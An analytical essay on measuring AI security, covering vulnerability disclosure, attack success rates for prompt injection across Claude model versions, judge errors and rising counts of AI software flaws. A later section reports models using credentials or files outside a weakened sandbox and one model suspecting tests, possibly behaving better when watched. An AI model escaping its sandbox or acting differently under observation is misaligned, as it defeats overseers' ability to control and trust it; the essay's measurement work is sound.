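Vendors' most practical reason for withholding details of a flaw is that attackers can use them before users have updated. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and will wait 30 days for reports it sends from January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The risk to users who haven't updated is a good argument for delaying details about installed software. The argument is weaker for a hosted service, because no unpatched copies remain once the vendor fixes it, although the same prompt injection might also work against a competitor's assistant.

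Microsoft acknowledges that some customers don't want notices that require no action. Its filter largely solves that problem.

The vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave other reasons for excluding AI flaws in particular. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI considered problems in the model a poor fit for bug bounties because it can't fix them directly. These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty or for leaving a weakness off a list of fixes, but a vendor could still publish how often an attack succeeds.

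### What vendors would need to publish

Outsiders could compare fixes much more fairly if vendors published a few facts about each one, without instructions for an attack:

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Type of flaw and affected product | Comparing like with like |
| Date reported | Measuring the vendor's response time |
| Date repaired for users | Measuring response time and the end of exposure |
| Who found it | Separating outside scrutiny from the vendor's own search |
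| Whether users were exposed, and for how long | Distinguishing a flaw caught before release from one that attackers could have used |

Claude Code's advisories give the type of flaw and the repaired version, and many credit the person who reported it, but they generally omit the date of the report. Microsoft's records for cloud flaws state that the repair is complete. Customers of both companies would also benefit from knowing when the flaw first reached them and whether the vendor had checked its logs for attacks.

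Vendors would have to include reports that are still open. Suppose a vendor receives 12 valid reports, repairs eight in 10 days each, and has left the other four open for 200 days. If it counts only completed repairs, its average is 10 days. With the open reports included, the average is at least (8 × 10 + 4 × 200) / 12 = 73 days, and it rises every day those reports stay open.

The vendor also needs to state which flaws its totals include, especially whether they count those found by its own staff or AI tools. Anthropic's dashboard for other people's software shows that a company can publish such totals without revealing how to exploit unrepaired flaws. The dashboard also includes Anthropic's caution that a released patch may not be widely installed. A similar table for Claude Code or Copilot could also count the flaws that the vendor repaired without an advisory.

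## Attack success rates across Claude model versions

The CVE records for Claude Code do not cover the model's tendency to follow instructions planted in a web page or file. Anthropic measures this separately by attacking each new model in a series of tests, and publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model. The main figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed in a given test.

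An attack success rate doesn't depend on whether a vendor requests CVE numbers, so it avoids many of the problems of fix counts. But it varies greatly with the test's design. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 4.7% or 63%, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Whether models should have CVE records

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against CVE records for models. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model is a file of numbers that a framework loads. NVIDIA therefore places the vulnerability in the software that loads the file, decides who may query the model and acts on its answers. It compares this to SQL injection, in which the database works as designed and the fault lies with the website that carelessly passes it an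 attacker's query.

NVIDIA suggests asking of any proposed CVE record whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to copy it, extract training data or mislead it. Its only exception is poisoned training data, because a deliberate backdoor is in a particular set of weights and users could learn from a record which file to replace.

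This works well for flaws like EchoLeak, which has a CVE record for the application, Copilot, but less well for NVIDIA's second question. All models are vulnerable to prompt injection, but some more than others. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. A company choosing between the two models would want to know that difference, but a CVE record would list both as affected.

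A separate register of model flaws could hold attack success rates. Each record would list the exact model version and its settings, the type of attack, the test, the number of attempts and the success rate. The vendor could add a new rate after each release. Customers would learn about weaknesses that a vendor had dismissed as expected behaviour, and researchers could check whether an attack on one company's model works on another's.

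The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one flaw. There are endless ways to reword a jailbreak, and if each got its own record, the totals would mean even less than CVE totals do. Grouping records by the attacker's goal would help, though people would still disagree about the groups. The register would also have to leave out the text of working attacks, at least until the vendor had responded.

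### Safety updates and regressions

Counting a model's safety updates can't replace such records, because the updates don't all reach the same users. A model's developer can retrain it, add a filter around it, or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. When Mythos 5 handled some conversations about self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely addressed the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, and planned to address it in training later. Other developers who build products on the model write their own system prompts, so they don't get the claude.ai update.

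A safety update can also loosen a safeguard. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new filters just as robust. If so, the update mainly removed false alarms, which is good for users, but counting updates would not distinguish it from one that stopped an attack.

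Fixes made by retraining are even harder to count, because retraining adjusts weights that many behaviours share, whereas a patch to ordinary software usually changes a few lines. Improving one behaviour can therefore undo an earlier improvement in another. Mythos 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that version 5.2 slipped on some measures of harmlessness, though most scores are still very high and the grading may sometimes be wrong.

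The same release can appear both better and worse than earlier models at resisting one kind of attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for putting this finding under a reassuring headline. Both accounts could be right, because they may concern different tests. Anthropic's own summary ranks Mythos 5 below one earlier model and above another on coding and computer-use safety. Simula's analysis also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

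Software teams catch regressions by rerunning old tests on each new version. The same approach works for models, and a table of old tests and new scores would be far more informative than a list of updates.

### Rates per attempt and per goal

Two different calculations go by the name "attack success rate":

**rate per attempt = successful attempts / all attempts**

**rate per goal = goals achieved at least once / all goals**

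A goal is what the attacker wants, such as making an agent send out a private file. Suppose a tester picks ten goals and makes ten attempts at each. Against model K, all ten attempts at one goal succeed and the other 90 fail. Against model L, one attempt succeeds for each goal. The attack success rate per attempt is 10% for both models, but the rate per goal, meaning the share of goals achieved at least once, is 10% for K and 100% for L.

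If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate can therefore be a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of web pages, if attackers can keep trying.

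The formula overstates the result when some goals are harder than others. These three cases all have an average of 1% per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Goals achieved after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 63% |
| 2% for half of the goals, 0% for the rest | 43% |
| 100% for one goal in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% |

Further attempts are wasted on easy goals the attacker has already achieved and on impossible ones. Very similar attempts also lower the total, because they tend to fail together.

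The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the rate would have risen from 4.7% to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Instead, the attacks still failed on more than a third of the targets after 100 attempts. Calculating the per-attempt rate from the 63% under the same assumptions gives 1%, about a fifth of the measured rate.

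Comparing a single-attempt success rate with a best-of-many rate can reverse a conclusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, and concluded that its own was more effective. But it gave the older method one final answer per harmful request. For its own method, it sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. With that many samples, a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

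Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition can achieve without any jailbreak. They took 160 requests from another study, in which plain requests to a small Llama 2 model had succeeded 31% of the time on the first try. They sent each request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, and 83% succeeded at least once. The most successful of the 17 jailbreaks in that study scored 88%, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The two results used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but repetition could account for much of that jailbreak's success.

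The same team also showed that differences in difficulty between requests affect the results. Across 100 requests, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most randomness settings. The rate for 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more of the almost impossible requests gained a small chance of success. A model's single-try rate can therefore stay the same while the model becomes easier to break with repeated tries.

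### Prompt-injection results for Claude

The table below collects results from Anthropic's system cards. The two articles in The Decoder cover Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. VentureBeat, a technology news site, covers Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, gives the coding results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The single-attempt results on the newer benchmark come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

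| Model | Test | Attacker | Attempts | Added safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | Prepared attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | – | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Adaptive | 1 / 200 | Off | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Adaptive | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Prepared attacks | 1 / 15 | – | 0.5% / 5.5% |
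| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | – | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Prepared attacks | 15 | – | 2.8% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Prepared attacks | 1 / 15 | – | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Adaptive | – | Off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Adaptive | – | On | 0% |

A dash means that the article cited gives no figure or setting. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the model's behaviour.

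The results for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the newer benchmark are the easiest to compare, because they come from the same test with the same number of attempts. Opus 5 has the lowest attack success rate, at 2.0%. In the same chart, Fable 5's rate is 2.8% and Mythos 5's is 2.6%, although the two have the same weights. That 0.2-point gap may be due to chance or to their different safeguards. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is much larger and probably reflects a real improvement.

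According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. One scenario out of 28 would be 3.6%, so a rate of 2.0% can't be the share of scenarios that failed. It is more likely an average over many sets of 15 attacks. Adding more attacks would make that average more precise, but 28 scenarios are a small sample of what people do with agents.

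The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 are not comparable, because attackers had 100 attempts in the first test and 15 in the second, and the tests used different benchmarks. Anthropic replaced the older benchmark when Claude models had nearly reached its limit.

In the coding tests, Fable 5's rate is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, according to the same card. Both are probably rates per attempt, since Fable 5's 0.41% would require more than 240 scenarios if it were a rate per scenario. If so, and if every scenario were equally easy to attack, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios for Fable 5 and about 99% for Opus 4.8. The true figures are probably lower because scenarios differ, but the improvement per scenario could still be much smaller than the fivefold improvement per attempt.

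Comparisons between cards are less reliable. The attack success rate in coding was 0% for Opus 4.6 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The newer model may be easier to attack, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker. Running the newer attacker against Opus 4.6 would settle the question.

In some tests, the safeguards matter as much as the model. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, with the safeguards stopping the attacks in three of them. For Opus 5 in the browser, the rate fell from 3.7% to zero with Auto Mode, a feature that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. A company that uses the model without Auto Mode should expect a rate closer to 3.7%.

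*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.1% for that model on the older Gray Swan benchmark, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure is suspiciously close to the 17.8% in the table, which is from a different test, so the comparison needs checking against the card.

For the current models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores for coding, science and other work but no prompt-injection rate, and refers readers to the system card for safety results. According to the page, many requests flagged by Fable's cybersecurity or biology filters go to older Opus models. Cybersecurity requests go by default to Opus 4.8, which had about twice Fable 5's attack success rate on the newer benchmark. A test of Fable 5.2 as customers use it would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8,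 so testers would need to report which model answered.

A different test does follow the same line of models up to version 5.2. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
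|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be. This test has no outside attacker, so it measures whether the model respects a boundary, not whether someone can trick it. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate in real use could be higher than 3.1%. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and also uses outside testers, reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the model's internal workings.

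### Fixed and adaptive attackers

In a fixed test, every model faces the same prepared attacks. The test is easy to repeat on a new version, but scores tend to improve for reasons other than better resistance to real attackers. Developers may train on similar attacks. The test's builders may also have kept attacks that worked on older models, which a new model can resist simply because it is different.

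Adaptive attackers learn from each failure, as real ones do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Claude's rates would not necessarily rise as far, but these results are a good reason to distrust a low rate from a fixed test alone.

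Claude's results also differ between the two kinds of test. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% for one prepared attack but 3.7% against the adaptive attacker in the browser without safeguards. The tasks differ too, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. Opus 5 leads the fixed benchmark, but Sonnet 5, an earlier model, did better in the browser, with a rate of 0.93%.

Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare over time because the attacker also changes. If an AI model writes the attacks, next year's attacker will probably be better than this year's, so a new Claude model could resist attacks better than its predecessor and still have the same measured attack success rate. Anthropic partly solves this by including an older model in the same round of tests, as it did with Opus 4.8 in the card for Fable 5.

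Human attackers are even harder to hold constant. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 includes a live bug bounty. A bounty's results depend on the size of the reward, who takes part and how much time they spend, so two bounties months apart are difficult to compare. But people may think of attacks that a prepared list or an automated attacker would miss.

It makes sense to use the fixed test to compare versions and the adaptive test to judge the remaining risk. If only the fixed score improves, the model has probably learned to resist the particular attacks on that list.

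### Judge errors

Somebody has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In large tests this judge is usually another program, often a language model, and it makes mistakes. Two figures describe them: the share of real successes the judge detects, and the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then:

**measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

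Suppose the judge detects 90% of successes and has a false-alarm rate of 3%. A new version of a model halves the true attack success rate from 2% to 1%:

old version: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 4.7%

new version: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 3.9%

The measured attack success rate fell by less than a fifth even though the true rate fell by half, because most of the measured successes are false alarms. Even a perfect model would score 3%.

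If the testers know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, they can correct the result by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates. For the old version, this gives (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3) = 2%. When attack success rates are low, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the corrected result substantially. If the false-alarm rate were really 3.5%, the same calculation would give 1.4%.

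The judge behind the newer Gray Swan benchmark must have a much lower false-alarm rate than the one in this example, since a rate of 3% would make Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate almost impossible. But small errors add up over repeated attempts. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per attempt would wrongly mark 1.5% of goals as achieved after 15 attempts, which is most of Opus 5's 2.0%.

A more serious problem for comparisons is that a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time against both of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge detects 76% of successes on the first system with a 16% false alarm rate, and 90% on the second with a 30% false alarm rate. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide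 this difference.

The same paper mentions a real case in which researchers' judges often mistook the unusual safe responses of Claude 2.1, an early model, for harmful answers, an error they rarely made with other models. Answer length may also affect a judge's errors, and language-model judges tend to favour their own output.

Prompt injection can be easier to judge than jailbreaking, because testers can often check what the agent did. If the goal was to send a file to a certain address, a log shows whether the file arrived. Judging whether a jailbroken model's answer is harmful is much more subjective. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from the study with 17 jailbreaks and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless requests raises a model's attack success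 rate even though it doesn't make the model unsafe.

### Zero successes

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If the true attack success rate is about 1%, zero successes in 300 trials is unlikely but possible. After *n* trials without a success, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

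For Opus 5 with safeguards in the browser, the rule gives 3/129, or about 2.3% of similar scenarios. This test can't establish that the model has solved browser-based prompt injection, though The Decoder's headline suggests it may have. Each scenario may have involved many attempts, which would strengthen the result for those 129 scenarios but add little evidence about new ones.

For the same reason, 300 attempts at one task are less informative than one attempt at each of 300 tasks. They might all fail because that task is easy to defend. The rule also assumes that future attackers resemble the ones in the test, so running more trials can't correct for test attackers who were too weak.

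### Comparison with OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reports robustness scores instead of attack success rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the scores that OpenAI published on 7 October for GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the attack is in material the model reads. If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rates are 0.01% and 2.87%.

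OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and the 2.0% for Opus 5 don't show which model is safer, because the attacks, tasks and judges were different. The number of attempts may also differ. The 2.0% is for 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure is for one attempt, the comparable figure for Opus 5 would be 0.2%, and GPT-6 Sol's rate would be about 14 times as high. If targets were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a 2.87% success rate for one attempt would grow to 35% after 15 attempts.

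Testing models on the same benchmark removes some of these obstacles. Anthropic used the older Gray Swan benchmark to compare Opus 4.5 with other companies' models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Attack success rates against the other companies' models reached 92%, and Opus 4.5 did better than both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. But Anthropic was comparing its own model with competitors, and all three models now have successors.

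Testing Google's current system requires deciding whether to test the model alone or the whole product. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes several layers of defense around the model. Classifiers scan emails and web pages before the model plans its work, fixed rules limit which addresses it can contact, and another agent checks proposed actions and asks the user to confirm the most consequential ones. A test of the model alone would leave out these layers. A test of the whole product would need a rule for how to count attacks that reach the confirmation prompt, since some users will click "yes". Comparing Gemini with these layers to Opus 5 without Auto Mode would mostly compare the safeguards rather than the models.

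*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models from several companies with the same attacks during long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other benchmarks with a success rate of zero for that model may have used weaker attacks. PromptArmor works on the risks of AI vendors, so it benefits from showing that models are vulnerable, and an independent repeat of its tests would be useful. The shared attacks could also skew the comparison if they were developed in earlier work on one company's products, because that company's model could then score worse than an equally vulnerable competitor.

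## The 2026 rise in counts of AI software vulnerabilities

Attack success rates describe one model at a time. News coverage of AI software as a whole mostly cites totals of published vulnerabilities, which rose steeply in 2026. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), a press release from the Russian security company, gives 935 recorded vulnerabilities in AI and large language model (LLM) services for the second quarter of 2026, ten times the number for the last quarter of 2025.

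A total like this can rise because there is more AI software, people search it harder, they record more of what they find, or the person counting treats more products as AI. The last three can raise the total without any new flaws.

### Kaspersky's tenfold rise

Kaspersky also counts 119 critical flaws for the second quarter, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025. Its figures imply that the last quarter of 2025 had about 94 flaws, about 25 of them critical. The critical share fell from about a quarter to about an eighth, so most of the growth was in less severe flaws. More thorough searching and recording would have that effect, but a change in who assigns the severity scores could too.

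Kaspersky's full report, *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, mentions over 200 CVE records in that quarter for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that first appeared in late 2025. If the total of 935 includes them, OpenClaw accounts for more than a fifth of it, and the rise without OpenClaw would be less than eightfold.

Kaspersky also changed its data source. *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q4 2025* took its statistics from the CVE list. The report for the second quarter of 2026 uses Kaspersky's own database, which combines the CVE list with a Russian government database and GitHub's advisories. Kaspersky warns in that report that figures for past periods may differ from those published earlier. The tenfold comparison probably uses the new database for both quarters, because Kaspersky charts 2025 and 2026 together. But some GitHub advisories have no CVE number, so the 935 is not comparable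 with another firm's count of CVE records.

Kaspersky concludes that developers of AI tools care more about adding features than about security. That may well be true, but we can't infer it from a count without knowing roughly how much each of the four causes contributed to the rise.

### What counts as an AI vulnerability

The best-documented count for 2025 is in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security firm Trend Micro. They searched CVE records for AI-related keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,130 AI-related records for 2025 and 6,086 for 2018 to 2025. Of those 6,086 records, 3,127 (51%) concern GPUs and AI hardware, mainly Nvidia's drivers and the software that runs calculations on its chips.

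Whether driver flaws belong in the total depends on the reader. A company that rents out AI servers should worry about a driver flaw that lets one customer's job access another's. Someone who uses a hosted chatbot can't do anything about it. The same driver may run on a gaming computer that has never run an AI model.

Girnus and colleagues don't give the number of GPU records for 2025 directly, but they forecast 1,000 to 1,300 for 2026 and describe this as a rise of 10% to 43%, which implies about 909. They also report growth of 21.6% over 2024, which implies about 748 in that year. The rest follows by subtraction:

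| Records | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related | 1,583 | 2,130 | 35% |
| GPUs and AI hardware | about 748 | about 909 | 22% |
| Everything else | about 835 | about 1,221 | 46% |

Leaving out the GPU records removes 43% of the 2025 total but makes the growth look faster, so a writer could choose the scope that suits their argument.

Removing every GPU record cuts the total for the whole period from 6,086 to 2,959. But the categories overlap, so some of those records also concern, for example, a model server. Removing only the GPU records that fall in no other category could leave as many as 5,077, the sum of the other seven categories.

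*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a narrower definition. One AI agent sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes, and another critiqued its choices. The system labelled 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) as AI supply chain, meaning ordinary flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and 0.52% (roughly 670) as adversarial AI, meaning attacks on the AI itself. It labelled the rest non-AI.

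Over the same years, Girnus and colleagues classed 3.3% of CVE records as AI-related, about twice Maugeri's 1.57%. GPU drivers could explain the difference. Without the GPU records, their share falls to between 1.4% and 1.8%, depending on how many of their 573 records from before 2021 concerned GPUs. The match with Maugeri's figure may be partly luck, since two classifiers can reach similar totals from different records.

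Maugeri's adversarial class is quite broad. It makes up a third of the AI-relevant records, whereas Ma and colleagues found that only 41 of 2,888 flaws in AI components depended on a language model's behavior. Maugeri's agents worked from CVE descriptions, and Maugeri recommends also using the full advisories in future.

Other definitions are wider or narrower still. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* searches CVE records for the names of AI products, such as Ollama, PyTorch and ChatGPT, and acknowledges that defining an AI vulnerability isn't straightforward. Such a list has to grow as new products appear, so each year's count uses a slightly wider definition unless someone also searches earlier years' records with the new list. Fluency Security, a security vendor, counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, excluding secondary tools, and found four for 2024, about 1/400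 of TrendAI's count for that year.

Google's analysts provide a third series. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security, it includes 2,076 flaws in AI-related software, of which over 1,500 date from 2026, leaving fewer than 576 for 2025. Converting the totals to monthly averages makes the different periods easier to compare:

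| Count | Period | Records | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 2,130 | 178 |
| Girnus and colleagues, without GPUs | 2025 | about 1,221 | 102 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | 2025 | under 576 | under 48 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | January–August 2026 | over 1,500 | over 187 |
| Kaspersky | October–December 2025 | about 94 | 31 |
| Kaspersky | April–June 2026 | 935 | 312 |

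Comparing TrendAI's average for 2025 with Kaspersky's for the second quarter of 2026 gives a rise of 75%. Google's own figures give a rise of at least 290%, and Kaspersky's give a rise of 900%.

Kaspersky's monthly rate is below Google's average for 2025 but well above it for 2026. The rates would be unlikely to cross like this if both counts used fixed definitions and covered the same software. Either Kaspersky's last quarter of 2025 was unusually low, or one of the databases began including new kinds of record.

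The same definition of AI software can also cover more programs over time, as existing programs add AI features. Kaspersky's ranking of AI projects, for example, includes projects that have only integrated AI tools. If a note-taking program with 30 flaws a year adds a chatbot in January 2026, the count of AI vulnerabilities for 2026 rises by 30, although the program would have had most of those flaws without the chatbot.

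### More AI software

Some of the growth does come from software that didn't exist before. The clearest example is MCP servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Girnus and colleagues found 95 CVE records for them in 2025 and none in 2024. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, so hardly anyone could have found flaws in such servers before 2025.

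The same figures suggest that the classifier makes some mistakes. Girnus and colleagues count 102 MCP records for 2018 to 2025, including 95 in 2025 and none in 2024. The other seven would have to date from 2023 or earlier, before the protocol existed, so they probably concern something else with the same initials.

Agents are a larger category. TrendAI's count of vulnerabilities in autonomous AI systems rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 782 flaws for the first eight months of 2026 in frameworks for building and coordinating agents.

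Comparing AI software with all other software gives a rough idea of how much of the growth is specific to AI. Google's analysts found that attackers had exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, or one in 431 of the flaws disclosed, which implies about 61,000 disclosures, or 7,600 a month. In 2025 the average was about 4,000. Disclosures of all kinds therefore rose about 1.9 times, and those in AI software at least 3.9 times:

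3.9 / 1.9 = 2.1

The count of AI software vulnerabilities thus nearly doubled with the general trend and roughly doubled again beyond it. New products and researchers' growing interest in AI targets both contributed to the second doubling. For 2025, the same calculation with TrendAI's figures gives a rise of only 14% beyond the general trend (1.346 / 1.179 = 1.14).

### More searching

In May 2025, the hacking contest Pwn2Own, which pays for working attacks, added a category for AI infrastructure. Girnus and colleagues, whose firm runs the contest, expect this to lead to more findings in 2026 because new categories have usually led to a surge.

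They attribute a jump in 2021 to one such search, of TensorFlow, and call the jump artificial. The search explains only about half of the jump. Their AI total rose by 345 that year, while TensorFlow added 166 more advisories than in 2020. They also credit Google with the search, although TensorFlow's advisories mostly credit researchers at Qihoo 360 and Baidu.

Browsers are a better test of how much searching alone can raise a count, because they are old products with a steady stream of fixes. Chrome 150, released on 30 June 2026, fixed 433 flaws. Chrome 138, the corresponding release a year earlier, fixed 11, according to Winaero's *Google released Chrome 138 with AI recommendations and enhanced security*. Google reported 401 of the 433 flaws. Outsiders reported the other 32, almost three times the total for Chrome 138, so they were probably searching harder too.

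In April, Bawa (2026) told Chrome developers in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was seeing more security bugs because AI models had become good at finding them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the system behind the rise. Models read Chrome's source code, using a collection of its past flaws and its full change history. A second agent criticises their findings, and the team repeats the search because the findings vary between runs.

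The timing supports this explanation, because the number of flaws Google was credited with finding rose faster than Chrome's developers could have introduced new ones. SecurityWeek's *Google's Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports a handful in each advisory in late March and early April, then 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May.

Some of the flaws were also old. One had been in the code for more than 13 years and let a compromised web page process make the browser read local files. New code seems to contribute far fewer flaws than old code. In May, Google's automated checks on code changes blocked just over 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users, while Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072. The checks surely miss some new flaws, but new code could explain the rise only if the checks missed nearly all of them.

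### How much Chrome's count rose

The 39-fold rise from 11 to 433 exaggerates the change because its baseline is a single small release. According to Google, versions 149 and 150 contained 1,072 fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. The average therefore rose from fewer than 47 fixes per version to 536, at least an elevenfold increase. NDTV's annual totals show a nearly fourteenfold increase.

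Even the count of 433 fixes varies by source. Digital Citizen's *Chrome 150 Fixes 382 Security Flaws Including 15 Critical Vulnerabilities* reports 51 fewer for the same release. The later total comes from Mondoo (2026), a security company that keeps a copy of Google's release note. In that copy, CVE numbers from about 13,780 alternate with some from about 14,400, so Google most likely numbered a second batch of vulnerabilities and added it to the list.

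A change in how Google lists fixes may also account for part of the rise. In 2025, Chrome's release notes usually listed flaws found by outsiders separately and grouped those Google found itself under a single line about internal audits and fuzzing. Google now publishes every flaw that reached the stable version, whoever found it, so a count of CVE records would rise from 2025 to 2026 even if Google had found the same number of flaws.

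Later releases had fewer fixes. Google (2026) lists 370 for Chrome 151 in July, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 for Chrome 153 in September, and TechSpot's *Google Chrome for Linux* gives 247 for an update to Chrome 155. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that Google is running out of flaws to find, because Chrome was also moving to a new version every two weeks, with security updates in between. SecurityWeek puts the total at just over 1,800 by the end of July, and NDTV puts it at 3,686 by October. The monthly average therefore rose from about 260 in the first seven months to about 630 in the next three.

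A single search had a similar effect on Firefox's count. Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos model with finding 271 of the vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox 150. Chrome 150's higher count of 433 fixes doesn't show that Firefox is safer, because Mozilla's figure covers only one model's findings while Google's covers findings from all sources, and neither company says how many flaws remain.

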